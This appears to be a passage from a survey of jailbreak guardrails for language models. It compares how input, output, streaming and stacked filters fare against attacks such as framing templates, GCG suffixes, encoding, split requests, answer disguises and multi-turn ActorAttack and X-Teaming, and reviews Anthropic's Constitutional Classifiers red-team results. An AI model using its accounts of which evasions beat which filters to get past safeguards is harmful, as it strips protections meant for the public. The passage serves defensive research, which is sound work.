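| GuardReasoner | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 36 | 74 | 96 |

The template column covers 1,000 prompts and the ActorAttack column 600, but the other columns cover only 100 each, so gaps of a few points in those columns mean little.

GuardReasoner was the strongest input filter overall. It lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) across these attacks and the Bengali prompts from 23.7 to 13.5 percent, while WildGuard lowered it to 14.3 percent. The two multi-turn attacks account for nearly nine-tenths of GuardReasoner's 13.5 percent. Among single-message attacks in English, GuardReasoner stopped almost everything except the divided requests.

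### Added framing text

Framing text puts a harmful request inside a role, a story or a set of invented rules. The request may stay in plain words, but it becomes a small part of a long message, and the surrounding text suggests a harmless purpose. A filter that scores the whole message can then give it a low score. The original Llama Guard let through more than half of the shared templates.

Prompt Guard, which Meta trained to recognise attacks, relies on a prompt's framing. It blocked all 1,000 shared templates and all 100 LLM-Fuzzer variants, but let through 94 percent of the TAP prompts, for which a language model had written new framing. WildGuard and GuardReasoner let through only 6 and 7 percent of the TAP prompts, presumably because they judge the request itself and depend less on familiar wording.

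A filter that looks for attack wording also misses harmful requests that have none. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 had an F1 of only 8.5 out of 100 on AEGIS 2.0, a general collection of safe and unsafe prompts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored 77.3. Prompt Guard can therefore supplement a content filter but cannot replace one.

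*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) later found the same weakness in the first version of Prompt Guard, after testing it on ten kinds of attack. Prompt Guard detected every prompt built on two well-known role-play templates, but only about a third of the prompts from TAP and from PAIR, another method in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt.

### Unusual characters and tokens

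Some attacks add a string of tokens that looks like nonsense to a person but makes the target model more likely to comply. The string changes how the target model responds without changing what the prompt asks for. It also makes the text improbable, which a perplexity filter can measure. For a prompt x of n tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

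where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50.

Wang and colleagues set the perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in JailbreakBench, a public test set, so the filter cannot block any of those requests. It also let through every prompt in the seven other columns of the table. For GCG, it let through 62 percent of the strings optimised against Llama-3 but 4 percent of those optimised against Vicuna-13B. On Vicuna-13B, it cut the attack success rate from 89 to 3 percent.

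Lowering a perplexity filter's threshold would block more strings, but probably also harmless text with unusual wording or formatting. In the draft-model experiments, a perplexity filter sometimes stopped more attacks than the other guards, but it was the least accurate on harmless prompts.

Guard models do well against these strings because the harmful request is still there in plain words, and because the attacker optimised the string against the target model, so it may not work on a different one. WildGuard let through 2 percent of the GCG prompts and GuardReasoner none. Prompt Guard was less consistent. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it stopped more than 90 percent of GCG prompts, but in Chang and colleagues' tests, it stopped only 18 percent of those aimed at ChatGLM3-6B and 60 percent of those aimed at Vicuna-7B.

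Encoding the request also removes the plain words, leaving mostly letters and digits that look meaningless but that a capable target model may be able to decode. Neither Prompt Guard nor OpenAI's moderation service detected any of Chang and colleagues' encoded prompts. Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters, detected all of them, although its score also counts attacks it caught only in the response. It may have decoded the text or treated it as suspicious. The study's harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, some with role-play, so they do not show how often Llama Guard 4 would block a harmless encoded message.

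### Disguised or divided meaning

An attacker can also disguise a request in ordinary language by replacing the revealing words, hinting at the subject or splitting the request into parts that the target model has to put back together. No single phrase is harmful, so a filter has to reconstruct the meaning before it can judge the request. Translation into another language also hides the familiar words, and Wang and colleagues group it with these methods.

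Their results with Vicuna-13B show the effect most clearly, because the model answered 78 percent of the divided requests harmfully without a guardrail. Prompt Guard lowered that rate only to 77 percent, and Llama Guard to 65 percent. WildGuard and the direct version of SelfDefend each lowered it to 33 percent, GuardReasoner to 15 percent, and the intent version of SelfDefend to 1 percent.

The two versions of SelfDefend differ mainly in their instructions. In the direct version, the model has to point to the harmful part of a prompt, and it often finds none because the attacker has removed it. The intent version has the model first identify what the user wants, which requires putting the parts of the prompt together. This version also had a lower false positive rate than the direct one, so its advantage did not come simply from blocking more prompts overall.

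### Intent spread over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, each message can be an ordinary question, but together they lead to harmful content, often because later messages build on the target model's earlier answers. ActorAttack, for example, approaches the forbidden subject through a series of related questions.

Unlike in the other failures, a filter that passes such a message may have judged it correctly. The message is harmless on its own, and a filter that blocked it would also have to block the same question from people with no bad intent. Asking the guard to summarise the user's intent does not help, because the intent of a single message looks innocent. The intent version of SelfDefend let through 77 percent of the ActorAttack prompts, compared with 70 percent for the direct version.

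ActorAttack's prompts are fixed, but X-Teaming revises its messages as the conversation goes on. X-Teaming succeeded in 91 percent of conversations with Llama-3 without a guardrail, and in between 91 and 97 percent with any of the seven input filters.

Newer work shows no sign of improvement. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated six of Wang and colleagues' attacks on Llama-3-8B. Llama Guard 3, which reads the prompt, let through 98.5 percent of the ActorAttack sessions. JBShield, which uses the target model's activations, let through 99.2 percent, and GradSafe, which uses the model's gradients (measures of how a change in each parameter would affect the output), let through 99.8 percent. Min and colleagues built versions of the guardrails that work on encrypted prompts, but these made the same decisions as the ordinary versions 99.7 percent of the time.

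### Newer guard models on single messages

Guard models have improved against the other attacks. Both studies used Llama-3-8B as the target and the same attack methods, so their figures for two generations of Llama Guard are roughly comparable. Some prompts may differ because AutoDAN, GCG and DrAttack generate new ones for each experiment.

| Attack | Let through by Llama Guard | Let through by Llama Guard 3 |
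|---|---|---|
| Templates | 56% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 21% |
| GCG | 39% | 3% |
| DrAttack | 84% | 39% |
| ActorAttack | 97% | 98.5% |

Llama Guard 3 also blocked only 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts. But its effect on harmful responses was smaller than it looks in the table. Averaged over the attacks in the table and the Bengali set, it reduced the ASR from 11.0 to 7.1 percent.

JBShield blocked 23 percent of the attack prompts on average, but this did not reduce harmful responses because Llama-3 would not have answered any of the blocked prompts harmfully. A filter that uses the target model's internals may tend to recognise the same prompts that the model already refuses. Wang and colleagues found a related problem with GradSafe, which let through 64 percent of attacks on Llama-3 but 99.5 percent of attacks on Vicuna, whose users needed the protection more because the model had less safety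 training.

Newer guardrail models can also miss many jailbreak prompts. In Chang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4 caught only 54 percent of prompts from WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreak prompts, and 49 percent of those built on one of the well-known role-play templates. These figures include attacks that it caught only in the response. But it also blocked only 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, so its developers may have set a high threshold for blocking.

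Chang and colleagues built GuardrailAgent, which compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks, then with summaries of attack methods from research papers. On ChatGLM3-6B, it detected 93.1 percent of attacks from the prompt alone, while Llama Guard 4 detected 67.6 percent. GuardrailAgent also blocked 1.6 percent of harmless prompts.

Guard models that reason before deciding have reached higher recall on WildJailbreak. Islam and colleagues trained ARBITER to write the strongest argument that a prompt is safe and the strongest argument that it is unsafe, and then to choose between them. It caught 96.2 percent of the jailbreaks. Islam and colleagues describe WildJailbreak as outside ARBITER's training distribution. However, many of the same researchers created both WildJailbreak and ARBITER's training set, WildGuardMix, so the test prompts may be more familiar to the model than attacks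 from an unrelated source would be.

### Known attacks, new attacks and retraining

Prompt Guard's record suggests that filters fail when attacks no longer resemble the data the filters were trained on, a problem called distribution shift. Comparing different attacks cannot prove this, because some may be harder to detect for other reasons. A better test is to leave a detector unchanged and measure its performance over time.

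In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated February to December 2023. They trained a 3-billion-parameter detector on the first month's prompts and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on new prompts, using human labels in one version and the detector's own labels, treated as correct, in another. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1 percent, the unchanged detector caught 95.8 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the retrained detector caught 99.7 percent with either set of labels.

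The experiment supports the distribution-shift explanation, but it tested only a mild shift. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, which the researchers combined with different harmful requests. Many prompts in later weeks therefore reused a template that the detector had already trained on. Piet and colleagues also left out multi-turn attacks, automatically optimised attacks and attackers who adapt to the detector. Self-labelling works only while the old detector recognises most of the new attacks. If it labels a new attack as harmless, retraining on that label will reinforce the mistake.

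Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor to detect new attacks. After a prompt produces a harmful response, the monitor keeps the framing text, swaps in ten other harmful requests and checks whether a small model answers those too. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it missed 4.1 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2 percent for the retrained detector, but it caught some GCG and AutoDAN prompts that the retrained detector had missed. The monitor cannot stop the first use of an attack because it needs a harmful response, but it can supply examples for the next round of training.

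New examples help more when attacks resemble each other. Chang and colleagues started GuardrailAgent with an empty library and added each prompt that the input check missed but the output check caught. After about 90 attack prompts, the input check detected 80 percent of attacks, up from 3 percent. For attacks built on fixed templates, detection reached nearly 100 percent after a few examples. Detection of TAP and PAIR stayed much lower because their prompts vary too much in meaning for one caught prompt to resemble the next.

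Guardrails can miss more unsafe prompts and block more safe ones when prompts differ from their training data. Islam and colleagues trained three versions of ARBITER on different datasets. The version trained on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, missed 10 percent of unsafe prompts in ToxicChat's own test set and 36 percent in WildGuardMix. The version trained on WildGuardMix missed only 8 percent of unsafe prompts in AEGIS 2.0, but it blocked 38 percent of the safe ones, compared with 6 percent of safe prompts in its own test set. The datasets define "unsafe" differently, so some of these errors reflect differences in policy, and training on more attack examples would not remove them.

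Distribution shift therefore explains a good part of the failures on framing text, and retraining fixes those that come from reused wording. Distribution shift does not explain the failures on multi-turn attacks well. A detector trained to block individual ActorAttack messages would learn to block harmless questions, so the remedy is to give the detector more context.

### False alarms

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the filters that caught the most attacks also tended to block more harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, whose prompts are harmless but look toxic, the direct version of SelfDefend blocked 22.1 percent. WildGuard blocked more than 10 percent. GuardReasoner blocked somewhat fewer than WildGuard, and Prompt Guard blocked far fewer than the other three.

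Prompt Guard's perfect score on the shared templates also depends on its threshold. When Piet and colleagues set the threshold to give an FPR of 1 percent, Prompt Guard missed 13.1 percent of their jailbreaks, which were also human-written templates from 2023. The two sets of prompts differ, so the threshold may explain only part of the gap. Still, a developer who needs an FPR of 1 percent should not expect Prompt Guard to block every known template.

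Another guard model, AprielGuard, caught 96 percent of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, almost the same share as ARBITER, but it blocked 31 percent of the set's harmless prompts, compared with 7.6 percent for ARBITER. A public chatbot's ordinary traffic mostly doesn't resemble these prompts, but if it did, even a 7.6 percent rate would mean a lot of refusals. ARBITER blocked 4.8 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain words such as "kill" in innocent contexts.

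### Delay

GuardReasoner was the slowest of the seven input filters and needed the most memory. Most of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested added no more than half a second, and an input filter can save time by blocking a prompt before the target model starts to write. When Wang and colleagues weighted ASR, pass-guardrail rate, delay, memory and false positives equally, Prompt Guard ranked first of the thirteen configurations and GuardReasoner, used as an input filter, ranked last. Prompt Guard let through 94 percent of the divided requests, so few developers worried about serious misuse would accept that ranking.

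Written reasoning causes most of the delay, and its benefit is uneven. ARBITER took 0.66 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as a comparable model that gave its verdict directly. Islam and colleagues compared the two approaches on nine combinations of training and test data. ARBITER's F1 was 0.2 to 6.3 points higher in eight of them and 3.2 points lower in the ninth. The average gain was about 1.5 points, and part of it came from a change in how they trained the model. GuardrailAgent's input check, which makes several calls to a commercial language model, took 6.8 seconds, long enough for a chatbot user to notice.

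Several designs from 2026 are meant to keep the benefit of reasoning without the delay. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) applies ARBITER's approach without writing out the reasoning, and reports a recall of 96.7 percent on WildJailbreak, slightly above ARBITER's. Its precision, calculated from its F1, is about 99.0 percent, against 99.2 for ARBITER, so the higher recall brought few additional false alarms. This is consistent with Na's finding that a guard's written reasoning seldom changes its verdict. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard model from Alibaba that gives its verdict in its first output token and writes an explanation only on request.

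Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, have a language model grade each prompt from 0 to 9 and use the probabilities it gives to the ten digits, so the model does not have to write anything. One instruction asks how malicious the prompt is and another how benign. If the average grades are s⁺ and s⁻, the final score is

$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^{+}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(9-s^{-})$$

A prompt graded 7 for malicious and 3 for benign scores 6.5. Asking both questions is meant to cancel some of the bias in each, and in particular to reduce false positives.

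Delays reported in different studies are hard to compare. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the same guard model took 14.3 milliseconds per prompt in one software configuration and 32.8 milliseconds in another, and a guard with 0.6 billion parameters took longer than one with a billion. Developers can also hide much of the delay by running the filter while the target model processes the prompt. SelfDefend does this and added almost no delay. Its intent version let through 36 percent of attack prompts on average, compared with 28 percent for the much slower GuardReasoner.

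## What output guardrails catch and miss

An output guardrail scores the target model's response, so it does not have to predict that response from the prompt. This helps most against disguised requests. When a target model works out a request that was encoded or split into parts, it often answers in plain words, which makes the harmful content easier to detect in the response than in the prompt.

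In small tests by Wang and colleagues, GuardReasoner prevented more harmful responses when it checked the responses than when it checked the prompts. Without a guardrail, Llama-3-8B answered 10 of 100 divided requests harmfully. GuardReasoner prevented two of those responses when it checked the prompts and seven when it checked the responses. ActorAttack, whose individual messages look harmless, drew 136 harmful responses to 600 prompts. Of these, 86 remained when GuardReasoner checked the prompts and 64 when it checked the responses.

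In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested input and output classifiers on jailbreak techniques absent from the training data. The output classifiers did better on these than on familiar techniques. One likely reason is that a new disguise changes the prompt but not necessarily the answer. Another is that the unfamiliar attacks made the target model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

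### Waiting for the response, or scoring it as it appears

A guardrail that scores the whole response can check all of the text before the user sees any of it, but the user has to wait for the target model to finish. Every guard model that Wang and colleagues ran on both inputs and outputs added more delay on outputs. In the draft-model experiments, a guard that read only the prompt rejected attacks in 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. The same guard took up to 334 seconds when it had to wait for a 72-billion-parameter model to finish its response on a single graphics processor. A commercial service would generate text much faster, but its users would still have to wait for the full response.

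Token-by-token scoring avoids most of this wait. If z_t is the filter's raw score after t tokens, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1, the system stops the response at the first token where

$$\sigma(z_t) > \tau$$

The highest score anywhere in the response therefore decides the outcome. A harmless response of 600 tokens gives the filter 600 chances to raise a false alarm, so one odd word can get the whole response cut off. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk in their probes by averaging the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and keeping a running average in use.

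The training labels are awkward too, because they describe whole exchanges. Two responses may open with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. A filter trained equally on every token would learn to score the shared opening at about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at token t by

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/T)}{\sum_u \exp(\bar z_u/T)}$$

where z̄ is the averaged score and T controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can give the opening a low score without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. Probes trained with neither the averaging nor the weighting let through the most attacks.

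A streaming filter may stop a response only after the user has read something harmful. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 attacks by cutting each response at the token where their output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17 percent), the text before the cut was already harmful. The system never blocked another 3.3 percent of attacks. A test that counts any flag as a successful defence, however late, misses harmful text shown before the flag. Cunningham and colleagues counted flags this way when they tested probes on stored attacks, and they acknowledge that the test may therefore underestimate the attack success rate (ASR).

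### Answers that look harmless without the prompt

An attacker can also ask the target model to disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe prompts that made a model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, or answer in metaphors and riddles. A filter that reads only the response then classifies it as harmless text about flavourings, because the substitution is explained only in the prompt. A capable output filter could still recognise disguises that can be decoded without the prompt, such as standard encodings.

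Scoring the prompt and response together supplies context that the response alone lacks. Llama Guard already did this for complete responses. Anthropic's exchange classifier does it while the target model is still writing, which also helps against requests split into pieces. The target model often has to reassemble the pieces before it can answer, and the reassembled text tends to resemble the coded text that the classifier was trained to block.

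Disguising an answer can also make it less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of this general type on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under the other. An attacker who gets an answer past the filter may therefore get a wrong one. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

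### The same guard models on prompts and on responses

Despite these advantages, output guardrails did not produce clearly lower attack success rates (ASR) than input guardrails in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives the ASR in percent for Llama-3-8B as the target, with each guard model checking first inputs, then outputs.

| Attack | No guardrail | Llama Guard, input / output | WildGuard, input / output | GuardReasoner, input / output |
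|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 7.8 | 6.2 / 6.1 | 0.4 / 2.0 | 0 / 2.3 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 49 | 45 / 39 | 0 / 9 | 1 / 5 |
| AutoDAN | 2 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| TAP | 13 | 14 / 15 | 3 / 6 | 3 / 5 |
| GCG | 13 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 | 0 / 4 |
| DrAttack | 10 | 10 / 9 | 8 / 6 | 8 / 3 |
| Bengali prompts | 4.4 | 4.4 / 4.1 | 4.4 / 3.5 | 2.9 / 2.2 |
| ActorAttack | 22.7 | 22.0 / 22.3 | 15.0 / 14.8 | 14.3 / 10.7 |
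| X-Teaming | 91 | 91 / 96 | 96 / 95 | 92 / 95 |
| Average | 23.7 | 22.7 / 22.5 | 14.3 / 15.8 | 13.5 / 14.1 |

The averages don't show that the relative performance of the two stronger guards, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, on inputs and outputs varied by attack. Both did at least as well on inputs as on outputs against the first five attacks, which surround a request with extra text. They did better on outputs against divided requests, Bengali prompts and ActorAttack, where harmful intent is harder to detect from the prompt. Many of the differences are only a few responses, but their direction is the same for both guards.

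Llama-3 answered 78 of the 1,000 template prompts harmfully. GuardReasoner's output version missed 23 of those answers, while its input version blocked all 78 prompts, probably because the attack text was itself a warning sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that the output version contributes little because it overlaps with the target model's own refusals. But refusals do not count towards the attack success rate (ASR), so this overlap does not explain the missed answers.

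The input versions also blocked more harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues' ranking scores imply that WildGuard's false positive rate (FPR) on OR-Bench was about 12 percent on inputs and 2 percent on outputs, and GuardReasoner's was about 10 and 2 percent. These estimates assume that the perplexity filter, which had the lowest FPR, blocked almost nothing. A prompt that looks toxic but is harmless usually gets a plainly harmless answer. The benchmark therefore compares a stricter filter on inputs with a more lenient one on outputs. If a developer lowered the output threshold until the two FPRs matched, the output version might well perform better, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

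X-Teaming succeeded in 95 or 96 percent of conversations against each of the three output guardrails, compared with 91 percent against no guardrail. Each test had only 100 conversations, so the increase could be chance, and the safest conclusion is that the guardrails had no measurable effect. X-Teaming revises its messages during the conversation, so it can try something else when it is blocked. GuardReasoner prevented about half of the harmful responses to ActorAttack, which also uses several turns but has fixed messages, so having several turns is not enough to defeat an output guardrail. But X-Teaming was also a much stronger attack on the unguarded model, so it is unclear from this benchmark how much of the difference comes from adapting.

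### What an output check adds after an input check

Most developers who use an output guardrail would place it behind an input guardrail, so that it judges only responses to prompts the input guardrail let through. Chang and colleagues tested this setup with jailbreak prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from ChatGLM3-6B, an older model with weak safety training. They counted how many prompts each guardrail system missed at the input and how many of those it caught at the output.

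| System | Missed at input | Share of those caught at output | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

Out of 1,000 such attacks, GuardrailAgent's input check would miss 137, and its output check would catch about 22 of those. The output check first looks for a refusal. If it finds none, it compares the response with a library of responses to known jailbreaks. These responses often share features such as accepting a forbidden role or giving step-by-step instructions. The check may miss a harmful answer that is written differently from those in the library.

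Attacks that pass an input check are harder than average for an output check to catch, perhaps because the two checks tend to miss the same ones. AutoDefense, a system of several cooperating language models that checks only outputs, caught 47.3 percent of the full set. That set included the easy attacks, whereas GuardrailAgent's output check handled only those that passed its input check, so the result is not evidence that AutoDefense is the better output check.

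GuardrailAgent learns only from missed prompts that its output check catches, so it would not have learned from about 84 percent of the missed attacks in this test. The output check adds an average of 3.6 seconds per query and raises the cost per query from about $0.006 to $0.009.

### Drafting the response with a small model

The draft-model safeguard described earlier tries to gain the benefit of checking a response before the target model writes one. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, a model with 125 or 135 million parameters writes 20 draft responses to each prompt. Llama Guard 2 scores each draft together with the prompt, and the system blocks the prompt if Llama Guard 2 flags more than 15 percent of the drafts. Jailbreak prompts often produced a few unsafe drafts even when most were safe, while harmless prompts almost never produced any.

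Drafting lowered the average failure rate by 17 percent with one draft model and 14 percent with the other, compared with having Llama Guard 2 read the target model's actual response. Drafting took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. Both approaches classified 98 percent of ordinary harmless prompts correctly, except in one case, where the guard reading the actual response got 99 percent right.

Twenty drafts from a tiny model give a guard more chances to find something harmful than the target model's single response does, and a small model with little safety training may comply where the target model refuses. This could explain why the guard did better with the drafts than with the real answer. But the failure rate counts every attack prompt that the guard labels safe, even when the target model refused and the guard was right to pass the refusal. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the measure,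 and the results do not show that drafting would lead to fewer harmful responses.

A small model can also be too weak to understand the attack. If only the target model can decode a request, the small model's drafts will not contain the harmful answer. The average improvements come from tests on GCG and AutoDAN attacks, not on encoded or divided requests.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the most thoroughly attacked output guardrails with published results. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of content to block and allow. The version for chemical weapons blocks subjects such as obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, but allows others, such as school chemistry and the safe handling of household products. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of allowed subjects essential for limiting wrongful refusals.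 When a new threat appears, developers can change the constitution and generate new training data from it.

A language model without safety training writes prompts for each category, then harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The developers paraphrase the remaining examples, translate them into other languages or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these changes. Automated attacks supply more examples, and harmless prompts from contractors help limit false alarms.

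The developers then fine-tune two language models on this data. The input classifier learns to block harmful requests, as well as prompts that try to set up a code so that the answer can't be read without the prompt. The output classifier reads only the response and predicts after each token whether the complete response will be harmful.

For the first large test, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable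 as a product.

On a random sample of the participants' prompts, a model without safety training had an ASR of about 16 percent, and safety training lowered this to 14 percent. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 percent. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier, compared with 15.9 percent for GuardrailAgent. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but Anthropic trained its output classifier for a narrow subject and set it to be very strict, which may explain some of the gap.

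An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed subjects. It lowered the attack success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent on 10,000 synthetic attacks about chemical weapons. It needed 23.7 percent more computing power and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. It was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

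According to Anthropic's account of its public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants had succeeded by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful methods included encoding text to get past the output classifier and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones. Participants could see from an automated grader whether each answer was good enough, which a real attacker would find much harder to learn, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

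### The 2026 successor

Constitutional Classifiers++ replaced the separate input and output classifiers with the exchange classifier. This roughly halved the rate at which people found serious weaknesses but increased computation by half. Cunningham and colleagues then added a first stage that uses less computation and sends only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing time but does not produce a refusal, so the threshold for flagging an exchange can be low.

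In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system decides those cases using a weighted average of the two raw scores. The probe shares fewer errors with the larger classifier than another text classifier does, so the two together perform better than either alone.

The table compares the versions, with costs scaled so that the first system is 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

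| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on live traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Its cost is clearly much lower, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the first, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and payments between tests. Participants in the reward programme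 found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports that its final system adds about 1 percent to computation and reduces refusals by 87 percent. The 87 percent figure compares the system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percentage points from the 2025 sample. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073 percent for their own version of the earlier system, and the reduction from that rate is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more often than the exchange classifier alone.

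### Classifiers on newer Claude models

Anthropic now also uses classifiers against cyberattacks. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 review of the models' system card, Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with classifiers added. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless cybersecurity work. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak it would rate as critical.

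A system may respond to a flag by switching models instead of refusing. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the cybersecurity classifiers make the system fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. After a false alarm, the user therefore still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. Researchers measuring the attack success rate have to judge the older model's response, because it may still be harmful.

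Even good classifiers protect only the traffic that passes through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contractors used models without these classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. During the first test of Constitutional Classifiers, a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to this fault.

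### When the response is in another language

A prompt and its response can be in different languages. An output guardrail that reads only the response has to handle only the response's language. If a Bengali prompt gets past an English-centred input filter and produces an English answer, the output filter could still recognise that answer as harmful. An English-centred output filter could miss a Swahili answer, even if the input filter could recognise the English prompt that asked for it. An exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together, has to handle both languages and connect a code explained in one with words used in the other.

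None of the experiments above isolates this effect. In Wang and colleagues' Bengali test, each guard model let through slightly fewer harmful responses when checking outputs than when checking inputs, but the counts combine Bengali and English answers. Sharma and colleagues included translation in both their training data and synthetic attacks, and their grader could score a harmful answer in French. But the 4.4 percent ASR combines translated attacks with many other kinds, so it gives no rate for any one language.

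These studies therefore don't test how much protection a guardrail loses when only the response changes language. A direct test would use the same harmful requests and answers, with each in English or another language, and compare recall across the four combinations at the same false positive rate. Streaming filters would need a separate test. Language models often split Bengali into more tokens than English, so an average over 16 tokens may cover less of the meaning, and the user may read more or less of a harmful answer before the filter stops it. The draft-model safeguard has another weakness, because a model with 125 million parameters may write too little sensible Swahili for the guard to find anything harmful in its drafts.

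## Stacked guardrails and attackers who adapt to them

Developers who run several guardrails expect one to catch what another misses. Security engineers call this defence in depth, and *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) notes that it features in the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The advice is standard, but "nobody says what a layer is worth", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

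### When miss rates multiply

Suppose that two guardrails read the same prompts, and an attack gets through only if both miss it. Let p₁ and p₂ be their miss rates and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share of attacks that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two guardrails have miss rates p₁ and p₂ and their misses are independent, both miss an attack with probability p₁p₂. If the misses are correlated, the probability is p₁p₂ plus their covariance, which is the correlation times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is √(p(1−p)).

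Two independent guardrails with miss rates of 0.2 and 0.1 would together miss 0.02 of the attacks. At ρ = 0.5, the covariance adds 0.5 × √(0.16 × 0.09) = 0.06, so they miss 0.08, four times as many. That is only slightly better than the 0.10 the stronger guardrail misses alone. For these miss rates, ρ cannot exceed about 0.67, at which point the weaker guardrail misses every attack the stronger one misses, so adding it catches no additional attacks.

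Stacking guardrails can increase false alarms, because a harmless prompt has to pass every guardrail. If each of two guardrails blocks 2 percent of harmless prompts, the pair blocks almost 4 percent when the errors are independent and 2 percent when they coincide. Guardrails that make different mistakes therefore stop more attacks but also block more harmless prompts.

### How often two filters miss the same thing

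Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the multiplication argument on filters for AI agents, which can run commands or delete files. Two language models acting as filters each missed 10.5 percent of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 percent of the time. They actually did so 5.2 percent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing one of the models with a list of text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent of the actions, but the pair missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent that multiplication predicts.

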